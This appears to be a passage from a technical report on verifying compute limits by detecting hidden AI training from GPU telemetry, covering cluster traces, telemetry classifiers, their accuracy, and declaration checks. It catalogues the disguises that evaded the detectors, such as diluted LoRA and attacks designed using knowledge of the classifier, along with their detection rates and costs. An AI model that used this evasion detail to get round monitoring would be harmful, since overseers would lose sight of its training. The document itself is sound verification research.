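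The sandbox sign can still help an inspector decide where to look. In the earlier example, a company has 100 training jobs, five of which train prohibited autonomous agents. Suppose the sign appears in all five and in 20 permitted jobs, perhaps because the customer-support models practise on an imitation ticket system. An inspector who picks one of these 25 jobs at random has a one in five chance of finding a prohibited one, compared with one in twenty without the sign. However, four out of five flagged jobs would be permitted, and a job that trained a prohibited agent on transcripts instead of in a sandbox would not be flagged.

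An inspector would have to look inside the sandboxes to learn what the training is for. A list of container images might distinguish jobs that train agents to break into servers from jobs that train them to fill in spreadsheets, but a company could use the same coding tasks to train either a permitted programming assistant or an agent meant to automate AI research. To tell these two apart, the inspector would have to see the tasks, the scoring rules and perhaps the company's plans for the model, which is much more intrusive than counting containers.

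### How ordinary engineering weakens the sign

Sandboxes are slow to start and use a lot of storage, so developers have good reasons to make them lighter, which also makes them less conspicuous. Yuan and colleagues replaced containers with private folders that the operating system keeps apart. Their method needs about 5% of the storage that containers do and cuts preparation time from about 90 seconds to 24. In CUA-Sandbox, many attempts share the same running software, and each keeps only its own changes. This reduced both memory per environment, by a factor of up to 9.2, and additional storage, by a factor of up to 504.

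Other changes mainly affect the bursts. Amazon now spreads out its requests to create sandboxes, with a default limit of 20 a second for each part of the system that sends them. In a DeepSeek test that started 8,192 containers on ten machines, loading images on demand reduced disk writes by 57% compared with downloading complete images to each machine. Amazon also tried reusing grading sandboxes up to eight times, which reduced the number created per grading by 29%.

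A verifier would therefore do better to count sandboxes over a whole day than to look for bursts, because spreading out the requests doesn't change the total. Reuse is also worthwhile only up to a point. When Yan and colleagues kept grading sandboxes ready in advance, reserved processor time rose to about two and a half times the usual amount without a clear gain in training speed, so Amazon still creates a new sandbox for each attempt by default. But if shared software like CUA-Sandbox's becomes standard, the daily count could also fail, because starting a new attempt would no longer create a container.

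## Lessons from public records of GPU clusters

Busy chips and bursts of sandboxes are suspicious only if ordinary clusters rarely produce them. The best public evidence about ordinary clusters comes from traces, which are logs of the jobs that a group of machines ran over several weeks or months. A trace usually includes each job's start and end times, the number of chips the user requested and how the job ended. Many traces also include utilization readings and a few include power readings, but they rarely label what the jobs were doing. Companies and universities publish traces mainly to help researchers design better schedulers, the programs that decide which job runs where.

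### The main traces

An early and much-studied trace comes from Philly, Microsoft's internal service for training models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examines 75 days of its logs. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) compiled a larger trace, Helios, from scheduler logs at the Chinese company SenseTime for *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. More than half of the jobs in Helios used no GPU.

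Alibaba has released two large traces. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, from its PAI platform. That trace mixes training and inference jobs but doesn't show which are which, because the scheduler had no access to what ran inside each container. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, from a cluster called ASI. This trace labels jobs as training or inference.

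The public records from Acme, a data centre at Shanghai AI Laboratory, are the most relevant to language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two of its clusters, Seren and Kalos, where the laboratory developed models of up to 123 billion parameters. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) covers a much smaller university cluster, but it has the most frequent readings and also includes data from the building's temperature and power sensors.

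| Trace | Period | GPUs | Jobs | GPU readings | Training or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Oct–Dec 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | Every minute | All training |
| Helios | Apr–Sep 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | None | Not labelled |
| PAI | Jul–Aug 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | Every 15 seconds | Not labelled |
| Supercloud | Six months, published 2021 | 448 | Over 1 million | Ten a second, for some jobs | A small part labelled |
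| Acme | Mar–Aug 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | Every 15 seconds | Labelled, no customer service |
| ASI | Six months of 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | At intervals | Labelled |

The Acme researchers inferred their labels from job names and the departments that submitted the jobs. In ASI, users supplied the labels. A verifier would have to treat both kinds of label as declarations. Samsi and colleagues removed job names to protect users' privacy, which also removed one of the best clues to what the jobs were.

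Some public traces, such as Microsoft's 2023 Azure inference trace and *BurstGPT* (2025), which records language-model use on Azure, describe users' requests and the models' responses. They can help researchers simulate realistic demand, but they don't show how the chips behaved while meeting it.

Vercellino and colleagues released power profiles in January 2026, and Wang and colleagues released recordings of fine-tuning and serving in October. Both datasets have reliable labels and frequent readings because the researchers ran the jobs themselves, but they don't include the crashes, half-finished experiments and idle reservations of a working cluster.

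### The Supercloud challenge

In 2022 the Supercloud team turned its labelled jobs into a public competition to test how well a program could use one minute of GPU readings to identify the neural network a job was training (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*).

The data came from 3,430 training jobs that the team had run and labelled by hand. The jobs trained 26 kinds of neural network, mostly for images, with a few for language and for graphs such as molecules. The most common kind made up only about 7% of the jobs, so a classifier would score badly by guessing. Each example contained 540 readings from each of seven sensors: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature, and power draw.

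Tang and colleagues prepared seven versions of the data. One used the first minute of each job, one used the middle minute, and five used a minute chosen at random. They then published baseline scores for others to beat.

| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on covariances | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest on principal components | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
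| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Support vector machine on principal components | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| XGBoost on covariances | Not tested | Not tested | 88.5% |

The best score, 93.02%, came from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It didn't see the raw readings. If *M* is the table of 540 rows and seven columns, after rescaling each sensor to a common range, the method computes

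*C* = *M*ᵀ*M*

A seven-by-seven table records how strongly each pair of sensors rises and falls together. Because the table is symmetric, it contains only 28 different numbers, compared with 3,780 in the original readings. It omits the order of the readings, yet a decision-tree method using the table did slightly better than the LSTM, which used the order. For XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, variation in utilization and variation in power draw were among the three most useful features.

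Every method except the support vector machine did worst on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs spend that minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for any network. A verifier might also struggle to classify jobs that stop soon after they start.

The challenge shows that coarse readings can carry a surprising amount of detail about a job. It did not test whether classifiers can tell training from inference, because every labelled job was training. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that classifiers can separate machine learning from other computing when nobody is hiding anything, but the labelled data contained no other computing.

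### Why the split matters

The 93% is probably too high, because Tang and colleagues seem to have put series from the same job in both the training and test data. A job that uses several GPUs produces a separate series of readings for each, all with that job's label. The 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 series, about five per job. Tang and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, but they don't say whether they kept each job's series together.

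The published counts suggest that the split did not keep each job's series together. In all seven versions, the test set is a fifth of the series, rounded up to a whole number. Moving whole jobs of different sizes would be unlikely to produce that result seven times. If every job had five series and the split was random, a test series would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one other series from the same job in the fitting data.

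If data from the same job appears in both the training and test sets, the model gets information about the test examples before it is tested, which is called data leakage. GPUs working on the same job have similar memory use, step times and pauses, so a model can score well by recognizing the job without learning the general characteristics of that kind of network.

Cutting a long recording into windows causes the same problem. Suppose a researcher records 20 training runs and 20 inference runs for ten minutes each, then cuts them into 30-second windows. This gives 800 windows but only 40 independent runs. If one training run held 41.3 GB of memory throughout, and a random split puts its windows in both the training and test sets, the rule "41.3 GB means training" will be right on that run's test windows but useless on the next run. Treating the 800 windows as independent also makes the result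 look more certain than 40 runs can justify.

The remedy is to keep related data on the same side of the split. How much data to keep together depends on what the detector is supposed to handle.

| Kept entirely out of the fitting data | Ability that the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random windows | Recognizing runs it has already seen |
| Whole jobs | Recognizing new runs of familiar software and models |
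| Whole model families | Recognizing training of unfamiliar models |
| Whole machines or GPU types | Working on unfamiliar hardware |
| A later period | Coping with changes over time |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right on every new undisguised run when its fitting data included other runs from the same type of GPU. When they fitted it on one type of consumer card and tested it on data-centre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50%. Accuracy was over 90% when they fitted it on one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another. Kimpson separated his recordings by day, which guards against a detector that has only learned one day's conditions, but all his data came from a single GPU.

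### Recognizing jobs on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators have long wanted to know what their users run, both for planning and to catch misuse. Samsi and colleagues suggested looking for cryptocurrency mining and password cracking. Kimpson lists studies by Copos and Peisert (2020), Köhler and colleagues (2021) and Karimi and colleagues (2024) that identified supercomputer jobs from their power use. Rahman and Tajdari cite Weakley and colleagues (2025) for separating machine learning from other work. *Minos* (2026) sorted GPU jobs by performance, power and power spikes, and none of the earlier methods it reviewed used all three.

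This research makes it plausible that a verifier could recognize workloads from outside. But the power and machine-learning studies assumed that users had no reason to disguise their work. An exception, described by Rahman and Tajdari, is a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processor counters to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. They predicted that miners might avoid detection by mining more slowly, which would reduce their profit. A developer hiding a training run would face a similar trade-off.

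### Small jobs and early failures

Even the unlabeled traces are useful, because they show the jobs a detector would monitor on a normal day. Most are short, with a median duration of two minutes in Acme, about three and a half for GPU jobs in Helios and about four for GPU jobs on the Supercloud. At least half of Acme's jobs would therefore end less than halfway through a five-minute recording.

Most jobs also use few chips, while a small number of large jobs use nearly all the computing time. In Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time.

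A detector's accuracy will therefore look very different depending on whether a verifier counts jobs or chip-hours. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs. Suppose a detector caught all 640 pretraining jobs but also flagged 3% of the 18,600 evaluation jobs by mistake. Almost half of its 1,200 flags would be false, but the false ones would account for only about 0.03% of the flagged GPU time. A verifier could safely ignore most flags on small jobs if it were looking for large runs, but not if it were looking for small fine-tuning jobs.

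Many jobs never finish. Users or errors ended about 30% of jobs in Philly and 37.6% of GPU jobs in Helios before completion, and about 40% of Acme's jobs failed. In Helios, users cancelled roughly 70% of jobs on 64 or more GPUs, often because the model was already good enough or clearly wasn't going to become good enough.

Failures also break up large training runs. Acme jobs that stopped because of a fault in the links between GPUs used 800 GPUs on average, and half had run for less than about two and a half hours. The developers then restarted from the last saved copy of the model. Fewer than 5% of Acme's jobs lasted over a day, although some models took far longer to train. A verifier who looked only for jobs lasting weeks would miss these runs, so the monitoring system has to link each job to its restarts.

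### Idle chips, evaluation and debugging

Low utilization is common during training as well as inference. Philly's GPUs averaged about 52% utilization while assigned to training jobs, partly because they had to wait for one another. On the Supercloud, median utilization for single-GPU jobs was 23%. Half of the two-GPU jobs had utilization close to zero, perhaps because people had reserved a machine to write and debug code. In PAI, the median task used the equivalent of 4% of one GPU, mostly because it was waiting for CPUs.

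In Acme, by contrast, the median GPU utilization was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other, with most readings near either zero or 100%. But a finer counter, which measures how much of the chip is active, had a median of only about 40%. A detector fitted to Acme's data could learn to associate training with utilization near 100%, and then miss much of the training in Philly.

Memory use is no more dependable. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin (2025) studied Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, and found that 55% of the jobs that requested GPUs with 80 GB of memory never used more than half of it. A rule that assumes training fills the memory would work badly there.

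The time of day may be a better clue. ASI's records confirm that customer-facing inference follows a daily rhythm that training lacks. This inference used a median of only 6% of the GPUs' processors. A chip that supposedly serves customers but is just as busy at 4 a.m. as during the day would deserve a closer look. It might still be running only inference, since operators can use spare capacity at night for other inference, such as generating data.

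Evaluation also makes workloads harder to classify because it happens alongside training. Acme's developers tested each saved version of a model on about 60 datasets, usually submitting the tests as a batch. In one coding test, only about half the job looked like steady inference. The GPU spent 29.5% of the time waiting for the model and data to load, and it sat idle for the last 19.0% while CPUs checked the generated programs.

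A detector trained only on smooth inference might wrongly flag this stop-and-start pattern. Running a few steps of a training program to find a mistake is training, so the detector would be right to flag that, but an inspector would still have to decide whether a two-minute test breaks the rule.

### How quickly the background changes

By 2021, Hu and colleagues doubted that Philly's 2017 data represented current workloads. The largest job in Philly used 128 GPUs, compared with 2,048 in Helios three years later. Philly's users mostly trained networks for images, speech and text, using designs that language models have since replaced. The Supercloud challenge included BERT, an early language model, but no model like those behind modern chatbots.

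The chips change too. Acme used NVIDIA's A100s in 2023, but by 2025 at least 59% of the accelerators in ASI came from other manufacturers. A detector that relies on NVIDIA's counters could not read those chips, and their own counters may measure different things.

Software can alter a signature even on the same hardware. When Acme's engineers rewrote their training program, a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs trained about 16% faster, with higher peaks of activity and shorter idle gaps. Software improvements sped up language model serving by up to 43% on one of ASI's non-NVIDIA chips. GPU sharing practices have also changed. PAI often ran several tasks on one GPU, so its readings could mix training with inference, whereas ASI's users rarely share GPUs.

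A verifier would therefore need to keep collecting labelled recordings and to test each detector on workloads recorded later than those it was fitted on. Public data doesn't keep up well with these changes. For example, *ATLAS*, a scheduling benchmark from 2026, still uses the PAI trace from 2020.

### What the traces leave out

No trace in the table contains a frontier training run. ASI is the largest by far, but Li and colleagues excluded the pretraining of Alibaba's biggest models, which usually runs on separate clusters. The largest generative-AI job they recorded used over 2,000 GPUs and 800,000 GPU-hours, about an eighth of the 6.9 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a prohibited run.

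RL training of language models is also missing as a category. Acme's developers were still preparing their systems for it when they wrote their paper. ASI's labels distinguish training, development, and two kinds of inference, but not RL. Users may have labeled rollouts as either training or inference, so neither label reliably identifies them.

The traces also do not identify any operator who was trying to hide training, so they can help measure false alarms but not how well a detector detects disguised training. Even false alarms are difficult to measure, because readings taken every 15 seconds or every minute are too infrequent to show a training step that lasts one second.

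The Supercloud data may be the best available for that test. Its frequent readings include five of the nine measurements that Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses, so researchers could run a reduced version of the detector on tens of thousands of real recordings. Most of the recordings are unlabeled, so researchers would still have to find out which flags were false. The data also comes from V100s, which are several generations older than the chips a verifier would now have to monitor.

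## Classifiers that learn from labelled examples

Public traces rarely show what a job was doing, so researchers who want to test a detector have to run the jobs themselves. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari recorded their jobs with the counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe. Both teams trained classifiers on their labelled recordings, then tried to evade them by disguising jobs. The classifiers were about 97 to 98% accurate overall, but they misclassified jobs that used some of the disguises more than half the time.

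### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB of memory. Besides the 867 training runs described earlier, they recorded 352 runs of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Three quarters of the inference runs used language models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

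The classifier works on 30 seconds of telemetry at a time. Nine counters give 270 readings in that time, and a program turns these into 166 features, such as the average power draw or how regularly the power rises and falls.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, which might check whether the power draw varies by more than 10%, then whether memory use is still growing, until it reaches a verdict. Each tree learns from a different random sample of windows, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. If 380 of the 400 trees classify a window as training, its score is about 0.95. A regulator worried about missing a training run could flag anything above 0.3, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to bother its customers might set the threshold at 0.8.

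To test the forest, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and classified each group with a forest fitted to the other four. They kept all windows from each run in the same group, which avoids the leakage that probably inflated the Supercloud scores.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall, or detection rate | Share of training windows flagged | 98.9% |
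| False-alarm rate | Share of other windows flagged | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of flags that were right | 97.4% |

Shorter windows worked almost as well, with 98.15% accuracy at five seconds. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8%, so much of the information seems to lie in combinations of features.

Splitting the data by run still leaves overlap between the training and test sets. The 1,404 runs came from only 162 workloads, so a forest had usually learned from other runs of the workload it was classifying. Rahman and Tajdari also left out one whole workload at a time, using only undisguised work, and average accuracy was 97.6%. Training on other runs of the same workload therefore explains little of the accuracy measured when splitting by run.

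They also tested the forest on each GPU model after training it only on the others. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% on the ninth, the B200. These figures are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because this test used only undisguised workloads. The forest had presumably been trained on many of the same workloads running on other GPUs, so the test shows that it can classify familiar workloads on new hardware. It needs training data from a variety of GPUs, since forests trained on a single type of consumer card often failed on data-centre chips.

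### Which features carry the signal

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, does not reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly.

The classifier therefore needs to know how the readings change over time. One way to measure this is autocorrelation, which compares a series of readings with the same series *k* seconds later:

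*r*(*k*) = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the reading at second *t* and *x̄* is the average. If the power dips every five seconds, *r*(5) will be high. Rahman and Tajdari calculate *r* for power, utilization and memory, with delays of 1 to 20 seconds.

One reading a second can't capture a cycle shorter than two seconds, and a training step on a small model is often shorter than that. For those runs, the forest has to use slower or less direct signs, such as how much the power varies relative to its average, how quickly memory use grows, how soon it levels off and how much of the time the GPU is idle.

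It is unclear how much of the 98.2% result depends on start-up behaviour in the memory features. Start-up takes up a fair part of a three-minute recording, and training programs may load data and reserve memory differently from inference programs then. A pretraining run starts up once and then continues for weeks, so an inspector who looked at readings from the second week would not see those differences.

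The version that Rahman and Tajdari designed for practical use has two forests. The first uses all the features to distinguish machine learning from other work. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because these vary with the chip and the model, and an operator could imitate the levels typical of inference.

### The dip at the optimizer update

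Gargiulo and Kulp studied one chip, the H200, in much finer detail. They used 17 families of open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. For each family, they made ten recordings each of inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation, in which the model processes several batches before each optimizer update. Another 250 recordings of non-AI work brought the total to 930. They reloaded the model for every recording so that traces of the previous job couldn't affect the new recording.

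For each model, ordinary training and inference mostly used the same batch size and 512-token sequences, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognizing large models or large batches. None of the 30 features measures the signal's strength. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and eight describe how it rises and falls.

Two forests, again used one after the other, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. They were right 97% of the time on model families that were not in the fitting data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955.

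The dip in current during the optimizer update can be measured with a simple formula:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

If the signal has a median of 100 and falls to an average of 32 for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.68. The signal is fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, so the depth stays near zero without an update. Idle periods can also produce deep dips, but their frequencies differ from those of an update.

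A verifier could use these signals with a slower probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives further evidence that training has a recognizable rhythm. Its verifier learned only from the power readings of Llama training runs on a single GPU, then measured how far other workloads were from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to it. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were further away. BERT, which learns from text in a different way, was near the boundary.

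ResNet-50's distance is a success under a limit on language models, since a verifier would not want to flag ResNet-50, but under a complete ban on training, not flagging it would be a miss.

### Detection of disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then added recordings of them to the data used to fit the classifier. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Once a classifier had learned from a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

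An operator could invent a new family, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the fitting data and measures how often the classifier detects it. The table groups these results by kind and compares them with those of a classifier fitted only to ordinary work.

| Kind of disguise | Families | Detected after learning only from ordinary work | Detected after learning from other disguises too |
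|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Using knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

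The average detection rate for an unseen family is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the two families designed using knowledge of the classifier. Since an operator would choose the disguise that works best, the lowest figures in the table are a better guide than these averages.

The multi-GPU results are encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to NVLink traffic. None of their nine counters measures this traffic, so the classifier presumably picked up its indirect effects, such as changes in power while GPUs wait for one another.

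The last row probably overstates how well the classifier would perform against a fully informed operator. Rahman and Tajdari designed those disguises against the fourth-round classifier, which missed up to 94% of the training. The 43% and 87% figures come from a newer classifier that had also learned from the other family of this kind. An operator with a copy of the newer classifier could design a disguise against it, and the detection rate might again fall to about 6%.

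Gargiulo and Kulp tested four kinds of disguise on all 17 model families, which gave another 680 recordings. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the average across the families.

| Kind of disguise | Detected after learning only from ordinary work | Detected after learning from the other three disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
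| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA is again the hardest case. When the detector had learned from diluted LoRA on other models, it identified diluted LoRA on a new model 86 to 100% of the time. An unfamiliar disguise therefore seems to reduce detection more than an unfamiliar model does.

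The added rule works because the forest's features describe the whole five-second recording, and a very short optimizer update barely changes them. The rule instead checks the single deepest dip. If that dip is deep enough and has the right frequencies, the rule changes the classification from inference to training.

Gargiulo and Kulp developed this rule for the disguise that got past their forest, so we can't tell from the 98% how the rule would do against a new disguise. The rule also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on recordings they hadn't used to set its threshold.

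Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU, which a power meter can detect but the GPU's counters don't record. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the disguises, it used 180 to 230 watts because they made the main processor work much harder.

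### What a disguise costs

In tests on four of their models, Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises reduced training throughput by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. An operator would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to train on the same amount of text.

Diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect, reduced throughput by 69% on Qwen3 4B, 65% on Llama 3.1 8B, 62% on Qwen3 14B and 34% on GPT-OSS 20B. The disguise may slow larger models less, which would make verification harder. But GPT-OSS is also the only mixture-of-experts model of the four, and four models are too few to separate the effects of size and architecture.

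These figures understate the slowdown for an operator who wanted to use LoRA anyway, because undisguised LoRA is faster than full fine-tuning. LoRA restricts what training can change in the model, so an operator who needs full fine-tuning would have to use one of the other disguises, which the hardened detector caught at least 99% of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting training or padding it with idle time would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. This is plausible for a company competing on price, but a government that badly wanted a particular model might pay three times as much or wait longer.

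### Can the detector stay secret?

Rahman and Tajdari call the case in which the operator knows the classifier's inner workings a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. This seems a fair description if a national regulator monitors domestic companies, because the companies have to accept the regulator's tools and the regulator can keep the details secret.

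If two rival states monitored each other's data centres, the operator of a monitored data centre would probably have the detector from the start. The country under inspection would want to examine the detector before installing it, to make sure that it doesn't leak secrets and that the other side can't use it to produce false accusations. The inspecting country would want to know that nobody has tampered with it. The two countries probably couldn't both trust a detector that only one of them understood.

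Secrecy might not last even if they agreed to it. A state can buy the same chips, record its own workloads and build a similar detector, with Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings as a starting point. It could then test disguises in private for months and use only those that worked. It would also learn something about the real detector from every accusation.

A treaty could instead make the detection method public but keep secret which chips will be checked and when. This helps against an operator who disguises training only some of the time, but does little against one who is willing to pay to disguise it permanently.

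A public detector therefore has to rely on signals that are expensive to remove. The most useful number for such a detector would be the cost of the cheapest disguise that reliably defeats it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the costs of disguises that their best detector usually catches, so a successful one could cost more or less.

### When training is rare

Even with no disguise, the 97.4% precision in Rahman and Tajdari's results wouldn't carry over to a working data centre. Their published rates imply that slightly more than half of their windows came from training. At a site that mostly serves customers, the share could be far smaller. If *p* is the share of windows with training, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

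share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 1% of windows are training, correct flags make up 0.01 × 0.989 = 0.00989 of all windows, and false flags make up 0.99 × 0.0306 = 0.0303. About one in four flags is therefore correct (0.00989 / 0.0402).

| Share of windows with training | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

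Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate therefore makes a larger share of flags wrong. If 1% of windows are training and an added rule raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points, the top of Gargiulo and Kulp's range, only 15% of flags would be right. For 90% to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

### Combining windows

A verifier can do much better by combining windows, as long as their errors are independent. At 1%, the odds that a window contains training are 1 to 99 before the classifier looks at it. A flag multiplies the odds by *d*/*f*, which is about 32. After one flag, the probability of training is 25%. After two flags from the same GPU it is 91%, and after three it is 99.7%. (This assumes that the GPU was either training or not training throughout.)

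But windows from the same GPU are not independent. A false-alarm rate of 3% could mean that the classifier flags every permitted job in 3% of its windows, or that it flags 3% of permitted jobs in every window and never flags the rest. In the second case, further windows from the same job add no information, and the probability of training stays at 25% however many of them are flagged.

Kimpson found an example close to the second case. He refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's forests to their published recordings and tested them on his own. The forest trained on disguises flagged all of his prefill windows and none of his decode windows. Its average false-alarm rate was 16.7% because he had recorded five times as much decode as prefill. If he had watched the prefill for another week, the forest would have kept flagging it falsely.

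The forest trained only on ordinary work flagged just 2.4% of the prefill, but it missed one training run that shared the GPU with inference. The forest hardened against disguises detected that run. Kimpson's version of the method was 91% accurate on the original recordings, compared with 97% for the original version, and he used different equipment and models. His figures may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector, but they show that an average can hide one workload that always causes a false alarm.

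Errors can also cluster in time. Kimpson trained a classifier on his own labelled recordings and ran it continuously with the three-of-five alarm rule described earlier. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of decode windows. Independent errors at that rate would have produced about one false alarm in 14 hours, but the monitor raised three in less than half an hour. This was partly because it started a new five-second window every second, so a single odd second appeared in five windows.

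A standard formula gives a sense of how much information is lost. If every pair of windows has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* windows are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. A GPU produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about ten.

Longer observation helps when a disguise works only some of the time. In simulations of a whole data centre's power use, Kimpson and colleagues found a disguise that hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, they still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it.

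A verifier should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of permitted job. But if inspectors learn from this that a certain prompt-processing service always triggers the detector, they may start to ignore its flags, which would make that service a good place to hide training.

### From small machines to large training runs

All of this evidence comes from single machines. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU and models of up to 21 billion parameters. Neither team recorded reinforcement learning or a large pretraining run spread across many machines. Most of the language-model training was fine-tuning or short experiments on small models.

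On a single chip, fine-tuning and pretraining involve the same three phases, so part of the signature probably carries over. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the machines must exchange so much data. This seems likely for ordinary runs, but their test collection can't confirm it.

Larger runs can also make the optimizer update harder to record. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update, by reducing the number of batches between updates where necessary. The large training runs discussed earlier had steps of about six to ten seconds. With a ten-second step, at least half of five-second recordings would contain no complete update. The verifier could record for longer, but would then have to check that the features still worked, because the update would take up a different share of each recording.

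The disguises were also limited, because Rahman and Tajdari wrote them all in PyTorch, a common programming framework for AI. They didn't test disguises written in specialized low-level GPU code, which gives an operator finer control over what the chip does. A state trying to hide a major project could afford engineers to write such code.

Both studies also used only NVIDIA hardware. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's accelerators have their own counters and power characteristics, so a verifier would need new labelled recordings from each before relying on a classifier for it. For chips in a rival state's data centres, the verifier might have to ask the operator to make those recordings and trust the operator to label them honestly.

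## Checking a chip against its declared work

Classifiers trained on labelled examples are weakest against disguises missing from those examples. A declaration check avoids part of this problem because the verifier tests whether a chip's readings look like the work the operator declared, rather than whether they look like training. Anything that doesn't look like the declared work raises an alarm, including cryptocurrency mining or a harmless program the operator forgot to mention.

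Checking a chip against its declared work makes hidden training harder to disguise. If the operator has declared that a chip serves a particular chatbot, hidden training has to look like that chatbot running on that chip, not just unlike other training.

### Recording the permitted work

Scher and Thiergart proposed the idea in 2024 because they had doubts about classifying a rival state's workloads. A classifier built on one country's chips may fail on another's, which may run different models and software or have a different design. They also worried that a state could disguise training as inference. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so an operator could hide training by running it at half speed, and a determined state might accept the slowdown.

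One proposal would let inspectors into the data centre for a limited time. While the operator runs its usual permitted workloads, the inspectors confirm what is running by reading the code, and they record measurements such as power draw and network traffic as a reference. They then give up their access to the code and only compare new readings with the reference. If the readings stop matching, the inspectors can ask to see the code again, and either find a violation or add a new workload to the reference.

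The operator could keep its most sensitive data secret. A model should produce much the same readings whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless prompts for the recording. The code is harder to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with little contact with home, until what they have seen is out of date.

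They thought the method could be ready in under two years, but left several questions open. A workload's signature has to stay stable over time and be specific enough that other workloads don't share it. Someone has to decide whether serving a model on 16 chips is the same workload as serving it on 128. Inspectors also need to be sure that the code they are reading is the code that is running.

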